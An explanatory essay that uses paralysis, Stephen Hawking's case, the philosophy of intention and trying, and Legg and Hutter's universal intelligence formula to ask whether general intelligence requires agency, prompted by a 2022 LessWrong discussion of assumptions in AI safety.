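# Does general intelligence require agency? Action, disability and assistive technology in the definition of an agent

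## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, rather than only one, such as chess. Agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a mind or a machine could have general intelligence without agency. People with severe paralysis often come up in the argument because some of them think as well as anyone but can do almost nothing without equipment. A definition of intelligence written with machines in mind also has to account for these people.

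A short exchange from 2022 contains most of the positions. It began with *4 Key Assumptions in AI Safety*, an essay by the pseudonymous author Prometheus (2022), which the index of the discussion forum LessWrong (2022) dates to 7 November. The essay describes four assumptions that researchers make about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with general intelligence in the sense just given. They assume that AGI will arrive before any other AI system becomes catastrophically dangerous, that it will be an agent, that it will pursue a goal instilled by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that its behaviour will be coherent, meaning that all of it serves one specific goal. Prometheus asked only that researchers notice they were making these assumptions, and did not call them false.

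The assumption about agency appears in the essay as "General Intelligence == Agency". Humans show that the two can go together, but Prometheus wrote that nobody knows whether they must. Prometheus's possible example of intelligence without agency was GPT, OpenAI's family of text-predicting models, which seemed "systematically myopic and non-agentic" because it predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Yet its output forms coherent sentences, paragraphs and stories, much as if it had planned them. If AGI could turn out like that, then much of the research on keeping AI systems to human purposes has covered only a narrow range of the possible systems, and too few people are studying how a powerful non-agent would behave.

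One commenter disagreed, writing that agency is "just part of the definition" because "Intelligence is steering the future", and steering requires both predicting possible futures and selecting some over others. On this view, GPT by itself is a simulator, not an agent, but any accurate simulator of human beings will contain simulated agents, and a person who uses such a simulator to make better decisions forms a single "cybernetic agent" with it.

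One critic of the definition offered Stephen Hawking as a counterexample. Motor neurone disease left the physicist almost completely paralysed, and he could act only through his wheelchair and speaking device. The critic argued that without them he would have lost all power to alter the future but remained exactly as intelligent. A defender of the definition replied that this is "just the difference between potential and actualized." Another commenter proposed giving up the word "intelligence" because semantics matters little if a simulator with no agency could still transform the world, perhaps catastrophically.

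### Agent and agency

Prometheus remarked in the essay that many people have their own definition of agency, and participants in the thread do define it differently. Philosophers have at least narrowed the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, very generally, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. But "agency" is also a common name for the capacity itself, in philosophy and elsewhere, and the difference matters in the case of paralysis. A person who cannot move a muscle exercises no outward agency (though doing a sum in one's head is arguably still an act), and the disputants disagree about whether that person keeps the capacity.

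The debate uses "agent" more narrowly than the very loose sense in which everything is an agent because everything acts on something, as acid acts on metal. The usual starting point is what philosophers call the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. It explains action in terms of intentional action, which is action done on purpose. Suppose you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know about. You turned on the light intentionally and alerted the burglar unintentionally, but you did both. Alerting him was something you did because it was the same event as turning on the light or, on a rival way of counting actions, because turning on the light generated it. Without the intentional act, you would not have done anything. On this conception, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, and its exercise consists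 of intentional acts and the unintended ones that come with them.

The standard conception also ties acting intentionally to acting for a reason. Anscombe and the early Davidson treated these as the same thing. When you flip a switch, wanting the room lit and believing the switch will light it, the want and the belief together make sense of your hand's movement. Davidson later adopted a causal account, now the standard theory, on which the want and the belief must also cause the movement in the right way. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip slips. His desire causes the man's fall, but he does not drop the man on purpose.

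The standard theory defines the capacity to act with a conditional. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a being can act on purpose if and only if its inner workings are such that an intention, or a desire with a matching belief, *would* cause the fitting movement, and not by a fluke like the climber's. This definition doesn't specify whether to consider the person's body exactly as it is or to imagine the person with a working channel to the world, and for someone like Hawking the choice changes the answer. He lacks the capacity if his body is kept as it is, because no intention of his would cause any movement, but he has it if he is imagined with a working channel, because an intention to give a lecture would then produce one.

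Some philosophers require more than the standard theory does, and others less. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their own desires move them. This kind of reflection would be a demanding requirement for general intelligence. Others, including Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe, locate agency in a power to start an action, which an agent could use for no reason and without prior intent. Alfred Mele defends the standard theory by arguing that it explains what it is to do something on purpose and was never meant to explain more sophisticated forms of human self-government.

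The standard theory also faces pressure from the other direction, because many animals seem to act without having anything as elaborate as a belief. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that a mere drive can sometimes explain behaviour as well as a desire can. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues therefore described a "minimal agency", in which an individual system regulates its exchange with its surroundings by its own norms. A bacterium swimming toward sugar qualifies because it has a boundary, changes what it encounters by changing how it swims, and does well or badly according to whether it stays alive, regardless of what anyone else wants from it. A thermostat also regulates a room, but the householder chooses the temperature. Defenders of the standard theory can accept minimal agency if they offer their own theory as an account of one important kind of agency, not of agency in general.

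Prometheus's essay describes an imaginary creature that is hard to classify under these definitions. It follows three rules: when it sees a tree, it reaches out; when it holds a banana, it peels it; and when it holds a peeled banana, it bites. It has no final goal, not even to eat as many bananas as possible, but Prometheus thought such a creature could still count as an agent. On the standard theory it probably would not, because nothing in it amounts to wanting a banana and believing that reaching will get one. On the minimal account, the answer depends on whether the rules are the creature's own or an engineer's.

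The choice of definition also changes which cases are hard. If "intelligence requires agency" means minimal agency, every living paralysed person counts as an agent, because the body still regulates its exchange of heat and air with the room, sometimes with a ventilator's help. The doubtful case is a text predictor on a server. If it means the capacity to act on purpose, the paralysed person becomes a hard case as well. The commenter who spoke of steering the future, which takes prediction and choice, clearly meant something closer to purposive action than to what a bacterium does.

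### Capacity, means and exercise

Even with the definition fixed, "can act" does not distinguish between capacity, means and exercise. A concert pianist on a train has the capacity to play a sonata she has learned, because she could play it if she had an instrument. In that sense she can play it. But there is no piano on the train, so she lacks the means, and in that sense she can't. Exercise is the playing itself, which she isn't doing.

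Any of these can be missing while the others are present. If the pianist gets off the train and walks past a piano in the station hall, she has the capacity and the means to play but doesn't exercise the capacity. A man who has never had a lesson and sits down at the same piano has the means but not the capacity. When it isn't obvious which is missing, a rough test is to ask what someone would have to supply for the sonata to be played. Someone who needs a piano lacks the means, while someone who needs ten years of practice lacks the capacity.

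This way of talking also treats the body as a means, which is less comfortable. If an injury cuts the nerves to the pianist's hands, she loses a channel but keeps the capacity in whatever sense she kept it on the train. One objection is that her skill lies partly in her hands, or at least in the parts of her nervous system that have spent decades driving them, so nobody could separate the skill from the channel as neatly as from the Steinway. That seems right for the piano, but it has less force for working out a proof, where the hand, on most views, mainly writes down what the thinker has found.

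Defining capacity as what a system could do *given* a channel isn't neutral either, because it implies that a system keeps its capacity when it loses the channel. Someone who thinks a power to act is a power to act here and now, with this body, can reasonably object to this definition.

In these terms, Hawking without his equipment keeps the capacity but loses the means, and therefore the exercise. The one-line reply about potential and actualized then seems to be a claim that the definition of intelligence requires only capacity. But "potential" is ambiguous, as Aristotle noticed. A child who has never touched a keyboard is potentially a pianist because she could learn, while the woman on the train is potentially playing because she has learned and lacks only a piano. A definition that requires only the child's sort of potential would include many things that nobody would call intelligent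 yet.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Intelligence requires agency" can mean at least four different things, and evidence that bears heavily on one of them may be worthless for another.

The claim may be about what the word means. The first commenter put it this way, and no observation of patients or machines could refute such a claim, just as no survey could find a married bachelor. Definitions can still be better or worse, depending on whether they sort the clear cases as competent speakers do and whether they pick out something worth having a word for. The Hawking reply challenges how the definition sorts the clear cases. The proposal to drop the word and talk about consequences comes from impatience with arguing over definitions.

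It may be the claim that a mind with no capacity to act could not have intentions. An intention is a commitment to doing something, unlike a wish (one can wish for rain) or a prediction. (Philosophers also use "intentionality" for aboutness, the property of referring to something, which thoughts and symbols can have. A belief about Paris has aboutness but commits nobody to going there.) The evidence is mostly argument about what kind of state an intention is, and accounts differ. For the early Davidson, an intention consists of a desire and a matching belief, and a paralysed woman who wants the window open and believes that a word to the nurse would get it opened seems to have both. Michael Bratman has argued since the 1980s that intentions are a distinct kind of state that organises plans over time and starts and guides action. A state that could never do any of this is less clearly an intention.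 Even if the claim is true, it shows that general intelligence requires agency only with the further premise that nothing could be generally intelligent without intentions. People are likely to disagree about that premise when they consider GPT's apparent planning of its stories, for which Prometheus put "plans" in quotation marks.

The claim that general intelligence requires agency may be causal, meaning that intelligence cannot develop unless the learner acts, or cannot last once action stops. The evidence must then be empirical, from infants, animals kept from moving, people paralysed since birth and people who lost all movement years ago. Development and persistence need separate evidence. Stephen Hawking was diagnosed with motor neurone disease as a graduate student of 21, after an ordinary childhood of walking, talking and handling things, so his case bears on whether intelligence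 lasts and hardly at all on whether it could have developed without action. Results in this area also tend to show that acting *helps*, as when babies learn faster once they crawl, and no number of such results would establish that acting is necessary. One clear case of a mind that developed without action would refute the claim that development requires it.

Or it may be a claim about other people's knowledge, that nobody could find out that a system is intelligent unless it acted in some way. The evidence for this claim concerns how often tests and instruments miss a mind that is there and how often they report one that isn't. People easily make the second kind of mistake. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that people watching simple animated shapes describe them in terms of what the shapes want and intend. The detection claim could be true even if intelligence itself required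 no action. For example, a woman who grew up normally and then lost all movement could have an intact mind that no one at her bedside could detect. Her intelligence would have developed through action and continued without it.

Realists about the mind hold that a being either has the right internal states or lacks them, so they find nothing odd in that description. It is harder to reconcile with the instrumentalist view Daniel Dennett defended in 1987, which holds that it is appropriate to ascribe mental states, and agency with them, when doing so helps to predict behaviour. The woman has no behaviour left to predict, so an instrumentalist needs another ground for saying that she is thinking, such as what she would do if someone gave her back a channel.

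## Is an intention meaningless if it cannot be acted on?

People who use intentions to link intelligence to agency often claim that an intention is meaningless if its owner can never act on it. They may mean any of three things. The first is that the intention has no content, so nothing makes it an intention to open the window rather than to shut it. The second is that nobody else could ever have grounds for attributing it to its owner. The third is that it makes no difference to anything.

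A letter at the bottom of the sea affects no one and cannot be read, but it still has content, unlike a spill of ink. The argument that general intelligence requires agency works only if an intention that cannot be acted on lacks content. Someone whose intentions could not be detected or never had any effect would be unlucky, but that is no reason to call her unintelligent.

### Content as the condition of success

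Some philosophers explain the content of beliefs through action. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous if, after some bad experiences, it refuses to eat them. The belief is true if the refusal is useful, that is, if the caterpillars really are poisonous. In 1990 J. T. Whyte turned this into a general definition called "success semantics". A belief and a desire together cause an action, and Whyte defines the belief's content as the condition that guarantees that the action fulfils the desire, whatever the desire is.

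Suppose you believe there is beer in the fridge. The belief leads you to go to the kitchen if you are thirsty, offer a guest a drink if you want to please him, or start on the dough if you want to bake beer bread. These actions have little in common except that they all succeed if there is beer in the fridge, so on this theory that is what you believe. A stuck fridge door could make them fail even if the beer is there, but a defender of the theory can blame that failure on a different false belief. Similarly, an intention to open the window is a state that would, if all went well, produce and guide your movements until the window was open.

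This definition depends on what a belief *would* cause someone to do, even if they never act on it, as most people who believe that Neptune is a planet never do. The same "would" causes trouble in the standard theory of agency. If a woman has lost all movement and we hold her body's condition fixed, no belief of hers would move anything, whatever she wanted, so no condition would guarantee success. Under this definition, all her beliefs about the world would have lost their content when her last muscle failed, including the belief that she is paralysed. They would regain it when an engineer connected her to a working device, although she had not changed her mind about anything.

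Few defenders of success semantics would want to accept that. They could ask what a belief would cause if the channel were working, or they could hold that her beliefs keep the content they acquired in the years when they guided her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a third option, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau's view that desires are states whose biological function is to produce action, whether or not they succeed. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, and likewise the woman's desire for an open window still has its function after her nerves have stopped carrying signals. In all three accounts, content depends on some link to action, but the link can be past or merely possible. This is a much weaker claim than that an intention nobody can act on has no content.

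### What an intention does in a plan

Michael Bratman's account of intention helps explain what an intention does before a person acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a man who wants clean teeth and believes that he must go to a dentist to get them. The want and the belief don't get him to set out until he intends to go. The intention settles whether he will go, which the desire left open. On Bratman's account, a person who has formed an intention also tends not to reconsider it, has to work out the means (which dentist, and on what day?), and rules out conflicting plans, such as lunch across town at the same hour.

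All of this can happen without any movement. Suppose the paralysed woman decides one evening to find out whether a theorem she half remembers is true. She stops wavering between the theorem and a letter she has been composing in her head. She now has to choose a method, and decides to try a proof by induction before she looks for a counterexample. Her decision also excludes the letter for now, because she can't follow the proof and rehearse her sentences at once. When she reaches the last step, she has done what she intended, though nobody at the bedside has seen anything happen. Her intention had a definite content, she acted on it, and it changed what she thought about for two hours and what she believed afterwards.

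The example works only if reasoning is something a person does. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mental Actions*, a review of an essay collection on the subject, observes that various authors have called reasoning, choosing and planning active, but that the sense in which they are active has received little theoretical attention. Galen Strawson thinks much less of mental life is action than people suppose. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, explains that Strawson restricts mental action to volition and what he calls catalysis, which is preparing the mind to receive thoughts. If he is right, the woman sets herself to think about the theorem, and the steps either come to her or they don't. But she can still intend to turn her mind to the theorem, and do it.

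Intentions about the outside world are harder cases, though they also guide thought. If the woman expects to receive a speaking device next month and intends to contest her brother's account of their father's will, she will start choosing her arguments now and dropping the weak ones. If the device never comes, the intention will still have shaped a month of her thinking. But it will never have controlled any outward conduct, and Bratman counts the control of conduct among the functions of an intention. Whether a state without that function is an intention or only something like one seems to be partly a question about the word, since her state would still have settled what she was going to argue, and it would still have been about the will.

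### Landry's patient and the act of trying

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, argued in 1890 that an act of will is complete once a person holds an idea steadily in mind and consents to it. Whether the body then moves is a matter of physiology, not of will. James thought that a man who wills a distant table to slide across the floor towards him performs as complete an act of will as when he wills to write and his hand writes, even though the table stays where it is. By the same reasoning, a paralysed man who wills to write has completed an act of will, though his hand does not move.

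Part of James's evidence came from a patient of the French physician Landry, a case Adams and Mele also discuss in *The Intention/Volition Debate*. The man had lost the feeling of his movements and could judge them only by looking. He could easily touch his thumb to each of his fingers with his eyes open, but when he shut them, the thumb still moved and met the finger only by chance. If the examiner prevented a movement he was trying to make, the man didn't notice and supposed that the limb had gone where he intended.

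This is good evidence that the man's intention had content. He thought his limb was in the particular position he had intended, so his intention was about that position even though the limb never got there. It is much weaker evidence about paralysis, because he wasn't paralysed. His brain could still move his limbs, but somebody else stopped the movement.

People with real paralysis often report a strong feeling of effort when they try to move, and James had to explain where it came from. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, thought they were feeling the nervous impulse as it left the brain. The neurologist David Ferrier pointed out that they were usually moving something. A patient paralysed on one side who tries to close the paralysed fist will typically clench the other without realising it. Ferrier also described a test in which healthy people hold out a finger as if on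 a trigger and imagine pulling it, without bending the finger. They feel effort, but according to Ferrier only because they are holding their breath and tightening their chest. If they keep breathing, the feeling disappears.

James accepted this explanation. If the feeling of muscular effort is feedback from muscles somewhere in the body, people who can no longer move any muscle should not have that feeling, however hard they try. They might still be trying, since James located the will in attention, but they would lack one of the ordinary signs by which a person knows that she is trying. What happens to the will after years in that condition is a question for clinical evidence.

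Twentieth-century philosophers used cases like these to ask what an action consists of. Hornsby (1980), in *Arm Raising and Arm Rising*, notes that "I raised my arm" can be true only if my arm rose, but that my arm could rise without my raising it. She asks whether some further condition makes up the difference. A natural candidate is that I tried to raise it. Hugh McCann had argued in 1975 that trying is generally present in intentional bodily action and has substantially the same features in paralysed people as in everyone else. If so, a paralysed person's attempt to move is an example, without the movement, of something that normally accompanies it. McCann identified this as an act of volition, or willing.

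The weak point is the step from paralysed people to healthy ones, who perhaps just move without trying. Brian O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby both resist this objection. In an argument associated with them, an onlooker wrongly suspects that your arm is paralysed. She can correctly predict that you will at least try to raise it, and you then raise it without any trouble. Her suspicion can't have added anything to what you did, so you would have been trying even if she hadn't been there. It does sound odd to say that a healthy man tried to pick up his cup. Defenders of the argument reply that we seldom mention trying unless failure was a real possibility, and that this doesn't make it false that he tried.

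Donald Davidson wrote that we never do more than move our bodies and that the rest is up to nature. In *Action and Trying*, McGinn objects that a paralysed arm belongs to nature as much as a weight that is too heavy to lift, so our most basic action is trying. He concludes that a being could in principle try without having a body. However, the bodiless mind he describes has a suitable causal connection to the external world, which he considers essential to action, so even this example has a channel of a kind.

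Other philosophers accept that paralysed people try but deny that this reveals an inner act of will. Timothy Cleveland rejects the inference from trying to willing. A runner's trying to win a race consists in the way she runs, and nobody supposes there is a separate event of trying behind it. But a paralysed man's trying doesn't consist in anything an observer can see, so a critic who uses the runner as a model still has to explain what his trying consists in. Adams and Mele offer a simpler account. They argue that intention, trying and feedback together fill the main roles philosophers have given to volition, which leaves little reason to believe in volitions as well.

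Whether an intention that cannot be acted on is meaningless doesn't depend much on which of these views is right. McCann, Cleveland and the others disagree about what trying consists of when a person is paralysed, but they all accept that she is trying, and a person who tries to raise her arm is trying to do something definite. Devices that read attempted speech from the brain also depend on the person trying to say something definite.

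### Intending what one believes to be impossible

Landry's patient expected his limb to move, but someone who has been paralysed for ten years doesn't expect this, and many philosophers think this changes what she can intend. James thought that people can wish for what they believe is out of their power, but can't will it. H. P. Grice argued in 1971 that you can't intend to do something unless you believe you will do it. J. David Velleman, writing in 1989, treats an intention as a kind of belief about what you are going to do.

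Davidson thought it too strict to require that someone who intends to do something believe they will do it. A man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may seriously doubt that the tenth is legible, yet if it is, he has made ten copies on purpose. Under Bratman's milder requirement, I can intend to stop at the bookshop on my way home while suspecting that I'll forget, but I can't sensibly base a plan on something I'm sure won't happen. Someone who knows that her arm won't move fails even this requirement, so she can't, or at least can't rationally, intend to raise it now.

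Whether paralysed patients intend to move depends greatly on how sure they are of their diagnosis. Asarnow argues in *On Not Getting Out of Bed* that patients who are unsure do intend to move, and that they confirm the diagnosis when nothing happens. A patient who is sure may still try if she has another reason to, such as a neurologist's request. Hornsby allows that somebody can try to do what he knows to be impossible, provided that he has a motive for the trying itself. The patient in this case presumably intends to cooperate with the neurologist.

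Knowing about the paralysis seems to get in the way of an intention more than the paralysis itself does. A man who wakes after an accident unable to move his arms can intend to reach for the telephone as genuinely as anyone, because he doesn't yet know he is paralysed. His intention fails, but it isn't meaningless. Once he finds out, he has a wish rather than an intention of that kind, so there is no such intention left to call meaningless.

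Someone who cannot act can also have a conditional intention. Asarnow suggests writing an intention's content in the form "to do such a thing in such circumstances", and those circumstances may never arise. For example, a woman who cannot speak may intend to tell her daughter the truth if she ever gets a way to speak. Her knowledge that she can't speak today doesn't conflict with that intention. If she became certain that she would never be able to speak, she would have nothing left to plan for, and her intention would be hard to distinguish from a thought about what she would have done.

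John Broome reaches a similar result without mentioning belief in impossibility. As Asarnow reports it, Broome holds that an intention is a disposition to act, and that a person with the disposition acts unless something prevents her. Paralysis can prevent her from acting, so it doesn't count against her having the intention. Broome also concludes that if a person is free to act now and doesn't, she never had the intention. Asarnow's main example is meant to resist this conclusion. He describes lying in bed, able to get up and intending to get up *now*, but not getting up for a while. If this is possible, as it appears to be, then even people who are physically able to act can intend to act now without doing so.

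### Creatures with no disposition to act

A paralysed person has moved in the past, or at least has the kind of brain that moves bodies. Philosophers have invented cases that remove even this connection to behaviour. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", people who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves, because of their values, never to wince or cry out. In a more extreme version, they don't even admit to being in pain. Putnam was attacking behaviourism, the view that being in pain is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. But a behaviourist could answer that super-spartans still have a disposition to scream, which a stronger disposition suppresses.

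In 1994, Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a deep interest in the local weather. The passage appears in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a blog post on theories of desire. The Watchers have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they lack the physiology for any behaviour and "are not even disposed to behave in any way." If such creatures are possible, wanting something can't be the same as being disposed to get it.

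Strawson argues against the most widely held theory of desire. On a standard version, to want a mango is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to get you one. Strawson instead explains desire in terms of feeling. A Watcher who wants sunshine is disposed to feel pleased when it seems sunny and displeased when it doesn't. This gives her desire a definite object without any reference to behaviour. One objection is that pleasure seems more like an effect of getting what you want than the wanting itself.

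Defenders of the link between desire and action can point out that dispositions often fail to show themselves. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, gives the example of a fragile glass that a sorcerer would cover with a protective coating whenever anything was about to strike it. The glass would never break, but it would still be fragile, because the coating doesn't alter the molecular structure that makes it so. Philosophers call a disposition like this masked. A disposition may also never be triggered, as when a glass sits in a cupboard for fifty years and nobody drops it.

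Paralysis looks much like a mask, which blocks a disposition without removing it. The brain states that would once have moved a hand to the window may still be there, but the route from the brain to the hand has failed. This defence is much harder to make for the Weather Watchers, because they never had such a route. One would have to say that they have a disposition to act that would be triggered by acquiring muscles, or perhaps by becoming a different sort of creature.

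In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) argues that triggers of this kind make the theory trivial. If any change can count as a trigger, then Milligan already has a disposition to create universes, triggered by being transformed into a suitably powerful god. He adopts Strawson's restriction that the trigger can't include turning the thing into an agent. Without that rule, a pile of chemicals would have a disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because someone could first arrange it into a person who likes Wagner.

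Milligan then adds a restriction of his own. The trigger can't include a change in what the agent considers desirable, or in her beliefs about which acts would achieve what she desires. Otherwise Gandhi would have had a disposition to commit mass murder, because he would have tried to do it if he had come to think it desirable and believed the moment was right. A person who would act only after such a change has, at most, a disposition to acquire a disposition. Milligan notes the complaint that this distinction is a quibble, and cites Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) in connection with it. He replies that the distinction matters in ethics, because a man with murderous dispositions is corrupt, while a man who could acquire them is at worst weak.

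Milligan says that paralysed people keep their dispositions and that this is part of what makes their situation frustrating. This may be less secure than he suggests, because his own restriction on triggers rules out a change in someone's beliefs about what works. The man who has just woken after his accident believes that reaching will get him the telephone, so he is ready to try and has the disposition. The woman who has known for ten years that nothing she does will open the window would try only if her beliefs about what works changed, so under the restriction she has only a disposition to acquire a disposition. Yet it would be very strange to say that she doesn't want the window open. If Milligan's restriction is sound, she is a better example of desire without a disposition to act than the Weather Watchers are, because people like her are undoubtedly possible.

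The alternative is to deny that the Weather Watchers desire anything, as Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker do, according to the same blog post. They propose that you desire something only if there is at least one kind of act that you don't regard as useless for bringing it about. This condition concerns what a person believes about her acts, so a paralysed man can satisfy it, but only if he still has some hope in his own efforts. But bereaved people want the dead back and know that nothing will bring them back, and Milligan is surely right that this isn't a pretend desire. A defender of the action theory can call it a wish, as some do with a mathematician's desire that pi be a rational number, but in the case of grief that seems only to rename the desire.

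The blogger who discusses Döring and Eker is more worried about evidence. We attribute desires to explain what people do, and since the Watchers do nothing, we would never have a reason to attribute any to them. This objection works against the Watchers, though it leaves open whether they have desires. The same writer compares desire to a magnetic field, which still exists after one compass breaks and before another arrives. We have more evidence that paralysed people have desires, because other people saw most of them act before they fell ill, and they have the same kind of brain as people who act.

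### Which intentions survive

Strawson says the Weather Watchers have desires but doesn't mention intentions. The omission matters because an intention, unlike a desire, commits a person to doing something. A Watcher who understood her condition could want rain tomorrow, but she couldn't intend to make it rain or to put up an umbrella.

She might still intend to work out tomorrow's weather from today's clouds. Strawson denies the Watchers overt behaviour, but Milligan points out that this leaves room for the kind of action involved in mental arithmetic. If she can direct her attention as the woman with the theorem does, she has intentions she can fully carry out. She would have no intentions at all only if she could do nothing even in thought, and ideas simply arrived one after another. It isn't obvious that we would call such a creature generally intelligent, since it could never decide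 to try a different approach to a problem. This is probably the best case for a link between intention and intelligence, and the agency it requires is the ability to direct one's own thinking.

Intentions to affect the outside world depend on seeing some prospect of action, even a mistaken or remote one. A man who hasn't discovered that he is paralysed can have them, and so can a woman waiting for a speaking device. Someone who is certain that she will never again affect anything outside her head probably can't form new ones, at least not rationally, so she loses a kind of commitment that other people have. But she still knows what opening a window would be, and she can want it open and work out how someone else might open it, so her thoughts about the window still have content.

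## Is agency part of the definition of general intelligence?

If intelligence is defined by what a mind gets done, a woman who cannot move may not count as intelligent, even if her thoughts have definite content. Psychologists disagreed about whether intelligence requires action long before anyone wrote about AGI. David Wechsler, whose tests became standard, defined intelligence partly as the ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". Lewis Terman, who brought Alfred Binet's original test into English, defined it as the ability to think abstractly. A statement by 52 experts mentions reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly, but not acting.

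In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected these and many other definitions and looked for common features. These were an individual in some environment, a goal, and enough novelty that the individual has to learn. They based their own definition on these features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They thought the experts' list was compatible with it, because reasoning and planning help people reach their goals. On their view, intelligence is the effect of such capacities, and a machine could achieve the same effect with capacities that humans lack.

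Their definition includes an agent, but they didn't claim that intelligence without action is impossible. They allowed that an agent with no objective, or no desire to use its intelligence on its surroundings, could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense". They set the case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Those are reasons for an engineer to ignore it, but they don't settle whether it could exist.

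### The formula

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula, which assigns any agent a score written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon):

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbol π stands for the agent, a rule that takes all the observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The symbol μ stands for an environment, a similar rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. A good agent will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.

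V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ over an unlimited future. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of them, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them.

The remaining part, the weight, depends on K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter based this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test is supposed to answer 10, although a polynomial that fits those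 four numbers equally well continues with 58.

This measures *general* intelligence because it sums over environments. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, gets a very low score because chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one.

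*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights. Nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a usable test from the definition. But the important choice for deciding whether intelligence requires agency is what to count as π.

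### Hawking's score

Suppose there are only two environments, one with a weight of 1/2 and a more complex one with a weight of 1/4. With his wheelchair and speaking device, Stephen Hawking can expect a reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.8 in the other. Without them he can expect 0.1 in each, the same as anyone would get by doing nothing.

| | Weight | Value with equipment | Value without equipment |
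|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler environment | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| More complex environment | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.65 | 0.075 |

Hawking's score falls by almost nine-tenths. By this measure, a nurse who switches off his speaking device at bedtime makes him much less intelligent until morning. The critic in the 2022 exchange raised this objection to defining intelligence as steering the future.

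But the score falls only if Hawking and his equipment together count as the agent. π is then a rule that maps what he sees and hears to synthesised speech and wheelchair movements. Without the equipment, the same history leads to silence, so π becomes a different rule with a different score.

Suppose instead that the agent ends at the brain. Then π's inputs are the signals that arrive along the sensory nerves, and its outputs are the signals that the brain sends toward the muscles. Switching off the speaking device doesn't change π, because Hawking's brain would still respond to any given history with the same signals. It changes his environment, where the signals that used to produce speech now produce nothing.

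The formula sums over all the environments in E, regardless of which one the agent is in. The sum still includes the two in which Hawking's signals work, and he still gets 0.9 and 0.8 in those, so his score stays at 0.65. Unlike this toy version, the full sum also includes environments in which the agent's actions have no effect, but it included them before the nurse touched the switch. Every agent gets the same reward in them, so they can't make Hawking score lower than anyone else.

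Drawing the agent's boundary at the skin gives the same answer for Hawking. In his later years he operated the device by tensing a muscle in his cheek, which he could still do with the device switched off. A woman who has lost the use of every muscle is a harder case. Her score collapses if the agent is her body, which no longer produces any output, but is unchanged if the agent is her brain.

Legg and Hutter don't say where the agent ends, and definitions of agency leave a similar choice open. They mention "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard" as a possible agent without asking whether the fingers belong to it. However, psychologists have long treated the way a person receives questions and gives answers as separable from the intelligence they want to test. Legg and Hutter report that Wechsler added non-verbal problems to his tests because he thought the Binet tests put deaf people, and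 people who didn't speak the language of the test, at a disadvantage. He would have had no reason to do this if hearing and speech had been part of what he was measuring.

When rating someone's intelligence, it is sometimes right to include more than the brain. A mathematician who works on paper does some of her reasoning with the pencil, and taking it away changes what she can solve as well as what she can communicate. But a wheelchair isn't part of its user's reasoning, and for the most part neither is a voice synthesiser, so including them seems wrong.

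### Was the reply about potential right?

The defender's reply, that Hawking would have kept the potential and lost only its exercise, is correct about Legg and Hutter's formula if the agent is only the brain. The score depends on what the agent *would* achieve in each environment, so it measures capacity. It even includes some of a child's potential, because V counts the rewards an agent earns after learning how to earn them. A slow learner scores lower because it misses early rewards.

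The reply works less well as a defense of the phrase "intelligence is steering the future", which echoes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer who founded LessWrong. Yudkowsky proposed measuring an agent's steering by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it brought about. The smaller the share, the stronger the steering, so a share of one in 1,024 counts as ten bits. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as the ability to steer efficiently in many different domains.

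If the definition counts what someone has actually brought about, Hawking adds nothing while his device is off, and the critic is right. A defender can avoid this by counting what Hawking would bring about if he had a way to act. That definition is sensible, but it no longer implies that a mind is unintelligent because it can't change anything. The critic raised Hawking's case to refute that implication, so the defender has conceded the point.

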